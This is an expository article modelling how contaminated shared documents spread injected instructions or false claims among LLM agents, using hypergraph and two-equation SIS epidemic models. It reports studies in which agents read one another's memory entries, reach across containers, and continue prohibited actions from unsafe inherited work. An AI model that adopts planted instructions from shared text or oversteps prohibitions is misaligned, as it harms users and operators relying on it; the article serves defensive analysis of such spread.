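# Hypergraph and Higher-Order Contagion Models of Shared-Document Exposure Among AI Agents

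## Shared documents, hypergraphs and the basic epidemic model

Hypergraph contagion models describe how a disease, a habit or a piece of information spreads through a population whose members meet in groups. Mathematicians and physicists developed them for households, workplaces and circles of friends, but they can also describe AI agents that read the same text. An agent here is a language model that reads documents, uses tools and writes output that others may read. A shared document is any stored text that more than one agent can read, such as a file, a post, a memory entry or a passage in a retrieval store.

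A shared document is contaminated if it carries an instruction or a false claim that can change a reader's behaviour and spread through what the reader writes. Exposure occurs when the document enters an agent's context, the text available to the model while it works. Adoption occurs when the exposed agent takes up the content, and the agent counts as infected from then on.

### How agents come to read the same document

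An AI assistant often writes a shared document because its user asks for one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass between personal assistants, gives the example of Alice, who has her assistant summarise a report and later draft a handoff document from it. Bob's assistant then reads the handoff. Each assistant has a private memory, and the only channel between them is the files their users exchange.

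Agents that work as a team usually have a common store as well. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists global vector stores, blackboards and shared documents among its forms. A blackboard is a text space that every agent can read and write, and in the system of *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) it is the agents' only means of communication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the context of agent i as a union of two searches with the same query q:

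context_i = R(M_i, q_i) ∪ R(M_shared, q_i)

Here R is the retrieval step, M_i is the agent's private memory, and M_shared is the shared memory. Anything one agent writes to M_shared can appear in another agent's context through the second term.

This happens even when nobody tells the agents about each other. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a key-value store, which the prompt presented to each agent as part of its own workspace. Two of the four held complementary halves of one computation. An agent read another agent's entry in 493 of the 501 runs in which one was available. But access to a store doesn't guarantee exposure. When the experimenters removed the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt, the number of runs in which agents using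 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, because the agents checked the store once, found it empty and didn't check again. Agents may also reject what they read. In one run, an agent read the value 77, which another agent had saved under the name the first agent used for its own result, but judged it incorrect and submitted its own answer of 52.

Many agents can read the same shared document. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments turned a shared package cache into a message board, and investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on it. Discussion groups are smaller on Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post and comment. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports a mean group size of 9.93 there.

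With retrieval, a search step selects the stored text that an agent reads. In the original design, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), a retriever takes the user's input as a query and returns the k best-matching passages, which the model uses as additional context. The system splits its documents into passages and indexes them in advance, then scores the passages against each query with a similarity function. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes sparse retrieval, which matches words, dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning, and hybrids of the two. The number k determines how many passages one query returns. How many agents a passage reaches also depends on how many of their queries rank it in the top k.

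Many current agents search without an index. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) proposes that agents search the raw files directly, and coding agents already work much like this. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) compared grep, a plain text-search command, with vector retrieval on 116 questions about long conversation histories, using their own agent software as well as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Grep generally gave more accurate answers, though scores also depended heavily on the agent software. In a contagion model, the search method matters only because it determines which agents have which text in their context.

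### Six agents and three documents

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of links, each of which joins two nodes. In a hypergraph, the links are called hyperedges, and each can join any number of nodes. Shared documents can be represented as a hypergraph in which the agents are the nodes and each document is a hyperedge that joins all its readers.

Take six agents, A to F. Agents A, B, C and D open the same report. Agents C, D and E read the same thread on a message board. A passage from a retrieval store enters the contexts of E and F. The incidence table has a 1 wherever an agent reads a document:

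| Agent | Report | Board | Passage | Hyperdegree (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Group size (n)** | 4 | 3 | 2 | |

Each column sum is a group size n, the number of agents that read that document. Each row sum is a hyperdegree m, the number of documents that agent reads. In *The effect of heterogeneity on hypergraph contagion models*, Landry and Restrepo (2020) split the hyperdegree into a list of counts, one for each group size. Agent C belongs to one group of three and one group of four, so its hyperdegree is m = 2.

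The same table describes a bipartite graph, with agents on one side, documents on the other and a link for every 1 in the table. *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses a version in which links have directions and dates, and reading and writing are separate events. The plain table has no directions or dates, so it cannot show that an agent that read the board on Monday is safe from a post that appeared on Tuesday.

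To get from the hypergraph to an ordinary graph, link every two agents that share a document. This is the pairwise projection. The report yields six links (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD), the board three (CD, CE, DE) and the passage one (EF). The link CD comes up twice, so the graph has nine distinct links, one of them with weight 2. Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues (2020), in *Networks beyond pairwise interactions*, a long review of the field, give the general formula:

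A = I·Iᵀ − D

where I is the incidence table as a matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the hyperdegrees. Each entry of A counts the documents that two agents have in common. As the same review points out, nobody can recover the original groups from the projection: if six separate files, one for each pair among A, B, C and D, took the place of the report, the graph would come out identical, weights included. The projection is also bulky. A document with n readers produces n(n−1)/2 links, so a board with 1,200 readers is either one hyperedge or 719,400 links.

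A simplicial complex is a hypergraph in which every subset of a group also counts as a group, a rule called closure. Under this rule the three documents of the example turn into fifteen groups of two or more agents (one of four, five of three and nine pairs). A group's order is its size minus one, so a group of three is a 2-simplex. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, defend closure for social life, where a conversation among three people also involves each pair of them. The rule is harder to justify for documents, because A and B can both have read the report without anything passing between the two of them alone. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks*, make the same point about mailing lists and group chats, where some pairs of members may never interact. The hypergraph is the better default for a readership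 because, unlike a simplicial complex, it can include a group without including every pair within it.

### The SIS model

The basic epidemic model, SIS, does not include groups. Every agent is either susceptible or infected, and infected agents become susceptible again after a while. For a language-model agent, recovery could mean that the content drops out of its memory or that an operator deletes the content. A recovered agent can open the same file and adopt the content again, so SIS is a more natural starting point than the SIR model, in which recovered agents stay immune.

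Let ρ be the infected fraction, the share of agents infected at a given time. In a well-mixed population, where any agent is equally likely to meet any other, it changes according to

dρ/dt = −μρ + βρ(1−ρ)

The first term describes recovery, which happens at rate μ for each infected agent. The second describes transmission. Each infected agent passes the content on at rate β(1−ρ), where β is the rate if all the other agents were susceptible and 1−ρ is the share that are.

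When ρ is very small, 1−ρ is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dρ/dt ≈ (β−μ)ρ. A small seed therefore grows if β is larger than μ and shrinks if it is smaller, so the epidemic threshold is β = μ. The reproduction number R is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects in an otherwise susceptible population. An infected agent stays infected for an average time of 1/μ and infects others at rate β, so R = β/μ and the same threshold can be written as R = 1.

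Suppose that agents recover at a rate μ of 0.2 per day, or after five days on average. With β = 0.3 per day, R is 1.5 and a small outbreak at first doubles about every seven days. It levels off when new infections balance recoveries, at ρ = 1 − μ/β, which here is one third of the agents. With β = 0.21, R is 1.05 and the long-run infected fraction is just under 5 per cent. This long-run fraction rises continuously from zero as β passes the threshold, and it is the same whether 1 per cent or 90 per cent of the population was infected at the start.

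On an ordinary network in which agents have about ⟨k⟩ neighbours each, β becomes the rate per link times ⟨k⟩. The threshold for the ratio of the per-link rate to the recovery rate is then 1/⟨k⟩, as in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*. In the projection of the six-agent example, agents have three neighbours on average, so the threshold is one third, although six agents are far too few for that figure to be reliable. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, notes that R > 1 guarantees an outbreak only in the deterministic equation, because a handful of infected individuals can all recover before they infect anyone. At the rates above, with R = 1.5, a chain starting from one infected agent in a large population dies out with probability μ/β, or two thirds.

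The SIS equation is a "mean-field" equation, which means it treats every agent as if it were exposed to the same average, the infected fraction ρ, rather than to the particular agents and documents around it. This simplification makes the equation easy to solve but ignores the tendency of agents that share a document to be infected at the same time.

### From pairs to groups

Bodó, Katona and Simon (2018) extended the SIS model to groups in *SIS epidemic propagation on hypergraphs*, work that dates back to 2015. Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno (2024), in *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, credit them with the first model of this kind. Its hyperedges are households and workplaces, and a person's infection rate is the sum of a contribution from each. A group's contribution levels off as more of its members become infected. Bodó and colleagues argue that in a workplace of 20,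 a rise from 5 to 10 infected colleagues need not double the risk. Iacopini and colleagues developed the simplicial contagion model to study how people adopt norms and new products. In a group of three, a susceptible member can catch the infection from each infected neighbour separately, as in ordinary SIS, and faces an extra rate of infection when both of the others are infected. If that extra rate is high enough, the long-run infected fraction can jump instead of rising smoothly as it does in ordinary SIS.

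One founding model weakens the effect of additional infected members and the other strengthens it, though both count as "higher-order". The term also covers both one-to-many exposure and many-to-one reinforcement, a distinction that matters a good deal for shared documents. In one-to-many exposure, a single contaminated document reaches several readers, and each may become infected from that one reading. In many-to-one reinforcement, several contaminated sources act jointly on a single reader, whose risk rises more than proportionally as the sources accumulate. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues classify models along these lines, by how many infected members it takes to activate a group and how many members the activated group then affects. *Social contagion models on hypergraphs* (2019) also keeps the two apart, noting that modern information spreading is often one-to-many and introducing critical-mass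 dynamics as a separate ingredient.

The same hypergraph is compatible with either infection rule. Suppose the board thread has readers C, D and E, and C is infected. Under the rule that Landry and Restrepo call individual contagion, E is at risk because one infected member is enough, whereas under their collective contagion E is safe until D is infected too.

The sources may also be in different documents. Suppose agent E reads both the board and the passage, and each alone, if contaminated, infects E with probability 10 per cent. If the two exposures act independently, which is what "simple contagion" means, both together infect E with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. A measured figure of 40 per cent would point to reinforcement. The model of Bodó and colleagues could not reproduce that figure without modification, because it adds the rates from separate hyperedges and so treats separate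 documents as independent.

Whether hypergraphs describe document-borne spread better than pairwise graphs depends on whether the spread involves reinforcement or only a large readership. In the basic models, only reinforcement produces bistability, in which a stable infection-free state and a stable infected state coexist under the same parameters. Access logs can show how many agents a contaminated document reached, but detecting reinforcement requires an experiment that varies the number of contaminated sources one agent sees and measures how often it adopts their content.

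## How a contaminated document carries infection between agents

A contaminated document spreads infection in a cycle. An infected agent writes the infectious content into a document, the document stays in place, other agents retrieve it, some of them adopt the content, and some of those write it into other documents. The cycle can break at any step, so a model needs a separate probability for each one.

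### The write–persist–retrieve–adopt cycle

Suppose an infected agent can write to one shared document that n other agents might read. The table lists a symbol and an invented value for each step. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Symbol | Event | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | w | The infected agent puts the content into the document before it recovers | 0.5 |
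| Persist | s | The content is still there when the readers come | 0.8 |
| Retrieve | r | A given reader's search or visit brings the content into its context | 0.5 |
| Adopt | u | The exposed reader takes up the content | 0.5 |

The expected number of new infections is R = n·w·s·r·u. With the values in the table, each reader becomes infected with probability 0.1, so 20 readers give R = 2. The process then repeats from the writing step for each newly infected agent.

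The value of w depends on the agent's work. An agent that only answers its own user's questions never writes to a shared document, even if it has read a contaminated one. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the chain of infection also ends wherever an assistant fails to retain or reproduce the content. Persistence, s, depends on the operator's habits. It is close to 1 for an append-only log and close to 0 for a scratch file that the operator deletes after every task.

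Small changes in instructions can change r greatly, as deleting a sentence did in the workspace experiment of Abrahamsson and colleagues. r can also be above zero where an operator assumes it is zero. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) used the default settings of a coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, to start two containers (separate environments for running software). From one container, they could read three freshly generated markers they had placed in the other. They supplied the address themselves, so the test showed that a path existed, but not whether an agent would find it.

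Wu and colleagues also measured adoption in 20 scenarios where an agent could carry out prohibited actions. They gave the agent unsafe, half-finished work generated by a modified model and told it to continue. Across four model configurations, agents carried out prohibited actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent of tasks with the unsafe history. An agent that rarely starts something harmful may therefore often continue it. But the agents received this history as their own earlier work, which probably influences them more than a file they happen to open, so the figures may overestimate u. The experiment did not test whether infected agents would infect others.

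### Why a document differs from a group in a room

A document can stay contaminated after its writer has recovered or an operator has shut the writer down, so it can infect a reader that was never active at the same time as the writer. In most hypergraph models, by contrast, a group has no state of its own. A household, for example, is dangerous only while one of its members is infected.

Timing alone can change the predicted spread considerably. Lee, Alves and Amaral (2021), in *Spreader events and the limitations of projected networks for capturing dynamics*, simulated spread among 76 physicians in a Chicago intensive care unit, using their real schedules. The physicians worked in teams of two, typically for a week, and infection could pass between teammates only during that time. The researchers then replaced the teams with fixed links between physicians for periods of seven days to twelve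 months. When they updated the physicians one at a time, the fixed links produced too many infections across a wide range of simulation settings, and individual runs varied less than with the real teams. The teams resembled documents in having start and end dates, but unlike documents, they could not hold an infection themselves.

The number of infected writers also matters less for a document than the number of infected people does for a room, because once a file carries the content, a second infected writer adds little. Higham and de Kergorlay (2021), in *Epidemics on Hypergraphs*, describe the same effect for a door handle or a water cooler, where doubling the number of users less than doubles the risk. They call it collective suppression.

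### A model with two equations

The SIS model needs a second equation to track documents as well as agents. The following pair is an illustration, not a published model or one fitted to data. As before, ρ is the infected fraction of agents, and y is the contaminated share of documents:

dρ/dt = −μρ + a·y(1−ρ)

dy/dt = −δy + bρ(1−y)

Agents infect each other only through documents. If every document were contaminated, a susceptible agent would become infected at rate a, which combines retrieval and adoption. If every agent were infected, their writing would contaminate a clean document at rate b. Agents recover at rate μ, and documents become clean at rate δ through deletion, correction or replacement.

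To find the threshold, follow one infected agent in a clean population with as many documents as agents. (With other numbers the ratio cancels out.) The agent contaminates b documents per day for 1/μ days, or b/μ documents in all. Each of these infects a agents per day for 1/δ days, or a/δ agents. The reproduction number is the product:

R = ab/(μδ)

A small outbreak grows if ab is larger than μδ and shrinks if it is smaller, so the threshold is ab = μδ.

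The long-run level follows from setting both equations to zero. The document equation gives y = bρ/(δ + bρ). Putting this into the agent equation and dividing by ρ gives μ(δ + bρ) = ab(1−ρ), and therefore

ρ = (ab − μδ) / (b(μ + a))

The numerator is zero at the threshold and grows steadily above it, so the infected fraction rises continuously from zero. The model has only one solution with infection, so the size of the initial seed doesn't affect the long-run level. There is no bistability, however many readers each document has. Bistability could appear if an agent needed two contaminated documents before adopting the content.

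When μ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 per day, R is 1.5, and in the long run 20 per cent of the agents are infected and 17 per cent of the documents are contaminated. If b falls to 0.07, R is 1.05 and just under 3 per cent of the agents are infected in the long run. With R = 1.5, an outbreak takes about 23 days to double once its growth rate has settled, compared with seven days in the ordinary SIS model, because one agent has to write a document and another has to read it before each new infection.

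### Slow removal and reinfection

Keeping the other rates fixed and changing only how long a contaminated document lasts gives these long-run levels:

| Average document lifetime | δ per day | R | Infected agents | Contaminated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 days | 0.1 | 1.5 | 20% | 17% |
| 50 days | 0.02 | 7.5 | 52% | 72% |
| No removal | 0 | No upper limit | 60% | 100% |

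When δ is small, even agents that rarely write contaminated content can sustain the infection, because contaminated documents accumulate. Without any removal, every document ends up contaminated, but the infected fraction of agents levels off at a/(μ + a), or 60 per cent here, because agents continue to recover.

In the ordinary SIS model, resetting every agent at once ends the outbreak because no source of infection remains. In the two-equation model, contaminated documents remain and can reinfect the agents. If documents last 50 days on average and the operator resets all agents once the infection has reached its long-run level, 72 per cent of the documents are still contaminated. About 18 per cent of the agents are infected again after one day, and about 45 per cent after five. Deleting the documents without resetting the agents also fails, because infected agents contaminate new documents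 at a rate of about 5 per cent of the collection per day.

Regular resets can stop the infection from spreading among agents, but how often they are needed depends on how long documents last. R falls below 1 when the agent recovery rate μ is larger than ab/δ. If documents last 10 days, agents need to be reset more than once every 3.3 days on average, and if documents last 50 days, more than once every 16 hours. Doubling the rate of document removal reduces R by as much as doubling the rate of agent recovery, so it is better to start with whichever is easier.

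### Contaminated objects and environmental reservoirs

Epidemiologists have long modelled diseases that spread through water or surfaces. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, gives an example in which infectious people shed pathogens into water that others drink. The reproduction number is the number of pathogens one person sheds while infectious, multiplied by the average survival time of a pathogen and the number of new infections per pathogen per day. The formula ab/(μδ) has the same structure. Brouwer also explains why some studies report the square root of this product. When infection alternates between humans and mosquitoes, counting cases in both gives the square root of the value obtained by counting only human cases. Counting both agents and documents would likewise turn an R of 1.5 into 1.22. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, but values from different studies are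 comparable only if they use the same version.

Whether the reservoir needs an equation of its own depends on its speed. As Brouwer notes, ordinary direct transmission is a good approximation when the environment changes quickly, and it may fail when pathogens persist. The same holds for documents. If they become clean much faster than agents recover, y stays close to bρ/(δ + bρ), and the two equations reduce to one:

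dρ/dt ≈ −μρ + abρ(1−ρ)/(δ + bρ)

For small ρ, this reduces to the SIS model with β = ab/δ. As ρ increases, the infection term levels off because infected agents increasingly write to documents that are already contaminated, much as in the workplaces modeled by Bodó and colleagues. The approximation fails for long-lived documents. In particular, it misses reinfection after a reset.

*Networked Multi-Virus Spread with a Shared Resource* (Janson, Gracy and colleagues, 2020) analyses an SIS model in which several subpopulations share a resource such as a water system. People can infect each other directly or through the resource, whose contamination rises in proportion to the number of infected people and decays at its own rate. For a single virus, the researchers prove a sufficient condition for exactly one stable state with lasting infection. The resource's contamination level has no upper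 limit, whereas y cannot exceed 1, so the equations fit a single file less well than a store where more copies mean more exposure.

*Multi-Layer SIS Model with an Infrastructure Network* (2021) extends the approach to a network of resources. In one simulation, the population cannot contaminate the resources, and their contamination decays to zero. In another, the population can contaminate them, and the virus becomes endemic in the resources as well. The first case corresponds to b = 0, where the contamination of documents with an average lifetime of 50 days would still take about 35 days to halve. The paper also gives conditions for calculating the resources' initial contamination from infection levels in the population. A similar method might help an operator who can observe the agents but cannot inspect every file.

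The lack of bistability also agrees with an older result. In 1976, Ana Lajmanovich and James Yorke introduced a network SIS model to study gonorrhoea, in which each node is a group of people. The survey *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021) states that in the homogeneous version, above the threshold, almost every starting point leads to the same endemic state. The two-equation model has this form, with all agents as one node and all documents as the other. *Epidemics in Multipartite Networks* (2013) studies the symmetric case, in which both transmission rates equal γ and both recovery rates equal 1, and finds that the virus survives if γ > 1. Setting a = b = γ and μ = δ = 1 in the condition ab > μδ gives the same threshold.

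The threshold ab = μδ is a hyperbola in the plane of the two transmission rates, so a low rate in one direction can offset a high rate in the other. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* reports thresholds of this shape for sexually transmitted diseases that pass only between men and women. *Spreading of sexually transmitted diseases in heterosexual populations* (2007) finds a higher threshold when the model separates the two kinds of node than when it treats them as one, so ignoring the alternation between them can make an outbreak look easier to start than it is.

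Models of contaminated surfaces come closest to the stepwise table for documents. *Model Analysis of Fomite Mediated Influenza Transmission* (Zhao, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2012) follows influenza virus from a cough to a surface (a fomite), then to a hand and to the nose. The model multiplies the amount of virus that reaches the surface by the fraction that survives each later transfer and by the risk of infection per virus particle. With the paper's parameters, 29 times as much virus settles directly from coughs onto a public table as onto a door handle. Hands pick up only 12 per cent of the virus on the table while it is still viable, compared with 83 per cent on the handle, but the table transmits more. By analogy, a long document that agents seldom retrieve could infect more of them than a popular one if it receives enough contaminated text.

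The analogy between shared documents and contaminated surfaces is limited because hands remove virus from the surfaces they touch. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, frequently touched surfaces therefore carry less virus. Reading a file does not change its content, so the thousandth reader is exposed to the same text as the first.

### When all readers adopt together

R is an average, so outbreaks with the same R can have very different chances of getting started. Suppose again that an infected agent has 20 readers and infects 2 of them on average. The readers may adopt independently, each with probability 0.1, or all 20 may adopt together with probability 0.1 and otherwise none does. Joint adoption is plausible when the readers run the same model with similar instructions, since wording that works on one copy may well work on the others.

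A branching process gives the probability that the outbreak dies out. It treats each infected agent as the start of a separate family tree. Let q be the probability that one tree eventually ends. If an agent infects k others, all k of their trees must end as well, which happens with probability qᵏ. Averaging over the possible values of k, where pₖ is the probability of infecting exactly k agents, gives

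q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

The value q = 1 always solves this equation, and the extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. The calculation assumes a large population in which the readers of each new document are still susceptible.

Under joint adoption, k is either 0 or 20, so q = 0.9 + 0.1q²⁰. Under independent adoption, each reader either stays uninfected (probability 0.9) or starts a tree that ends (probability 0.1q), so q = (0.9 + 0.1q)²⁰. The values in the first table give an intermediate case, because all readers depend on the same writing and persistence steps, which both succeed with probability 0.4, and each reader then independently retrieves and adopts the content with probability 0.25.

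| How the 20 readers adopt | Equation | Probability of dying out |
|---|---|---|
| All together or not at all | q = 0.9 + 0.1q²⁰ | 0.918 |
| Independently, if the document is written and persists | q = 0.6 + 0.4(0.75 + 0.25q)²⁰ | 0.672 |
| Independently in every case | q = (0.9 + 0.1q)²⁰ | 0.181 |

R is 2 in all three rows, and the first generation accounts for most of the difference between them. With joint adoption, 90 per cent of outbreaks end before another agent is infected, compared with 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, with independent adoption. But one successful joint adoption infects 20 agents, and the probability that all 20 of the resulting trees die out is only 0.918²⁰, or 0.181. An operator who has seen several contaminated documents fail to spread therefore has little evidence that the next one will fail too. Eight separate introductions, each with a 92 per cent chance of dying out,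 together have about an even chance of starting a lasting outbreak.

*Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population* (Miller) proves a general version for random networks with few short loops. For a fixed average probability of transmission, an epidemic is most likely when all infected individuals are equally infectious and least likely when some infect all their neighbours and the rest infect none, as in the rule of joint adoption. The threshold is the same in both cases, and so is the share of the population that an epidemic eventually reaches, provided that individuals are equally susceptible. *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (Miller, 2008) finds similar bounds for networks that may have significant clustering, where an individual's neighbours are often linked to each other. These results concern the SIR model, but they also support the point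 that R alone is not enough to estimate how likely one contaminated file is to start an outbreak.

### Epidemics on random intersection graphs

A random intersection graph assigns individuals to groups at random and links any two who share a group, so it is the pairwise projection of a random hypergraph. Britton, Deijfen and colleagues (2007) derive an epidemic threshold for such graphs in *Epidemics on random graphs with tunable clustering*. In their model, an infected individual contacts each neighbour independently with probability p and then becomes immune. The size of a local outbreak is the number of individuals that one infected member infects in a group, directly or through other members. The reproduction number is the average size of a local outbreak multiplied by the average number of groups per individual, and a large epidemic is possible only if it exceeds 1.

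Increasing the clustering while holding the average number of neighbours at four puts individuals into fewer but larger groups. With p = 0.2, the reproduction number is 0.8 when there is almost no clustering, which is too low for a large epidemic. It approaches 4 as clustering approaches its maximum, because one infection in a very large group reaches almost everyone there. But the probability of a large epidemic falls to zero at that extreme, because hardly anyone belongs to a group.

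Ball, Sirl and Trapman (2010), in *Epidemics on random intersection graphs*, allow more varied group sizes and memberships, as well as random infectious periods. They prove that a large outbreak has a positive probability if and only if a threshold parameter R* is greater than 1. Two features limit the model's use for documents. In a large population, two of its groups almost never share more than one member, whereas agents on the same team may read many of the same files. The groups also have no state of their own, so a group becomes harmless as soon as its infected members recover. Fernley, Hirsch and Valesin (2026), in *The contact process on a bipartite spatial network*, study a model in which groups pass infection to individuals. They place individuals and groups at random points in space and connect those that are close enough. They find that the conditions for the infection to survive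 are substantially more complicated than in a comparable model with only one kind of node.

Britton and colleagues point out that a random infectious period also creates a positive correlation between the infections of an individual's neighbours, because someone who stays infectious for a long time is more likely to infect each of them. A document's random lifetime has the same effect on its readers. If the two-equation model becomes a random process with as many documents as agents, one infected agent starts a lasting outbreak with probability (ab − μδ)/(a(μ + b)). At the rates used earlier, with R = 1.5, this is about 11 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the ordinary SIS model with the same R. The probability is 25 per cent if the process starts from one contaminated document instead, because the writing step has already succeeded.

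## How infection risk depends on the number of contaminated sources

The infection function f(i) gives the rate at which a susceptible agent becomes infected when i sources are infected. Its shape determines whether the risk rises in proportion to i, more slowly, or faster. In most hypergraph models, i is the number of infected members of one group. In an experiment on a language model, i is more likely to be the number of contaminated passages in one context. The shape of f can differ between these two counts, even for the same agents.

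### The main forms of f(i)

The table is for a group of six agents, so a susceptible member has five others who may be infected. Multiplying the table's relative values by a transmission rate β gives the actual rates. In every row, f(0) is zero.

| Form | Formula | i = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Saturating | min(i, 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
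| Power law, ν = 0.5 | i^0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Power law, ν = 1.5 | i^1.5 | 1 | 2.83 | 5.20 | 8 | 11.18 |
| At least one | 1 if i ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold of three | 1 if i ≥ 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All others infected | 1 if i = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The linear form is simple contagion. Bodó and colleagues use the saturating form min(i, c) as a stand-in for smoother curves that level off. In their simulations, where each person belonged to one household and one workplace, a higher c led to a larger epidemic. They describe their choice of f as artificial and leave fitting it to real data for later work.

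A power law with ν above 1 represents reinforcement, while ν below 1 means that each further source adds less risk than the one before. The last three rows are all threshold rules. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues show that a threshold of 1 gives "at least one", and a threshold equal to the number of other members gives "all others infected". Any threshold above 1 combines reinforcement and saturation, because the risk jumps when i reaches the threshold and then stays flat.

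Since f is a rate, adoption percentages from an experiment have to be converted to rates before they can be compared with the table. A constant rate f acting for a time t infects an agent with probability P = 1 − exp(−f·t), so f is proportional to −ln(1 − P). If independent sources each infect 10 per cent of agents, as in the earlier example of agent E, then two, three, four and five of them infect 19, 27, 34 and 41 per cent. The rate rises linearly with the number of sources, although the percentages rise more slowly. If two sources infected 40 per cent, the rate would be 4.8 times as high as with one source, which corresponds to a power law with ν of about 2.3.

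### Individual and collective contagion

Landry and Restrepo compare individual and collective contagion, the two extremes of the threshold family, in a population with groups of two (links) and three (triangles). A triangle transmits at rate β₃ when at least one member is infected under individual contagion, but only when two are infected under collective contagion. Links transmit at rate β₂ in both cases.

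The equations are simplest when every agent belongs to k links and k triangles. At an infected fraction ρ, at least one of two other members is infected with probability 1 − (1−ρ)², or 2ρ − ρ², and both are infected with probability ρ². With recovery at rate μ, this gives

individual: dρ/dt = −μρ + k(1−ρ)[(β₂ + 2β₃)ρ − β₃ρ²]

collective: dρ/dt = −μρ + k(1−ρ)[β₂ρ + β₃ρ²]

When ρ is very small, the ρ² terms are negligible. The epidemic threshold is then β₂ + 2β₃ = μ/k under individual contagion and β₂ = μ/k under collective contagion. With k = 4 and μ = 0.2 per day, μ/k is 0.05. If β₂ is 0.01, a small outbreak can grow under individual contagion once β₃ exceeds 0.02. Under collective contagion, the outbreak dies out however large β₃ is, because two infected agents almost never share a triangle.

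The sign of the ρ² term matters at higher infection levels. It is negative under individual contagion, where a second infected member in a triangle adds no risk. Landry and Restrepo's phase diagram for this case has one region with infection and one without, but no bistable region. Under collective contagion, the term is positive, and a large enough β₃ produces bistability.

Landry and Restrepo also study a "hipster effect", in which a trend's popularity within a group puts people off it. If one infected member is enough to trigger the effect, the term in square brackets becomes (β₂ − 2β₃)ρ + β₃ρ². The ρ² term is positive even though the groups only hinder the spread, and they find a narrow bistable band. This happens because the resistance saturates while infection through links keeps growing. A moderator that posts one warning, however many agents are infected, might have a similar effect.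 The rule that bistability requires reinforcement therefore applies to basic models in which groups only transmit.

### Which form fits a single contaminated document

When agents read a single shared document, it is natural to model their infection risk as depending on whether at least one of its writers is infected, because a second infected writer adds little risk once the document is contaminated. But the number of infected writers affects how much of the time the document is contaminated.

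This effect is easy to calculate. Let each infected member contaminate a clean document at rate g, let cleaning remove the content at rate δ, and let a reader become infected at rate a while the document is contaminated. If i stays constant for long enough, the document is contaminated for a share gi/(δ + gi) of the time, so

f(i) = a·gi/(δ + gi)

The table gives the values relative to f(1).

| g/δ | Share of time contaminated with one infected writer | i = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
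|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fast cleaning) | 9% | 1 | 1.83 | 2.54 | 3.14 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 10 (slow cleaning) | 91% | 1 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

The infection risk from a shared document rises almost linearly with the number of infected writers if an operator cleans the document often, but depends almost entirely on whether at least one writer is infected if nobody cleans it. The risk never rises more than proportionally with the number of infected writers, so having many of them does not produce reinforcement on its own.

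This is the collective suppression that Higham and de Kergorlay illustrate with the door handle and the water cooler. *Mean Field Analysis of Hypergraph Contagion Models* (Higham and de Kergorlay, 2021) adds the example of a photocopier. If someone cleans it regularly, sharing it with four infected colleagues may be less than four times as risky as sharing it with one. In the formula above, regular cleaning lowers the risk for every i, but it also brings the risk from four writers closer to four times the risk from one, so the growth is furthest below proportional when nobody cleans.

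Their opposite example is sharing a car with several infected colleagues, which may multiply the risk by more than the number of colleagues if a person falls ill only above a certain viral load. The closest equivalent among documents is a claim that readers believe only after several entries confirm it. In that case, i must be the number of contaminated entries, and a threshold function is more suitable.

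### Assumptions about f

The models assume that f(0) = 0, meaning that a group with no infected members infects no one. A persistent document violates this assumption, so the two-equation model tracks contaminated documents separately. Agents may also start harmful behaviour without exposure, as some did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. If f(0) is above zero, the system has no infection-free state, and the epidemic threshold is no longer sharp.

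A second assumption is that only the number of infected members matters. A coordinating agent whose notes all the others follow counts the same as an agent whose notes they ignore. The function also depends only on the current number, so it does not account for a contaminated source that an agent saw an hour ago.

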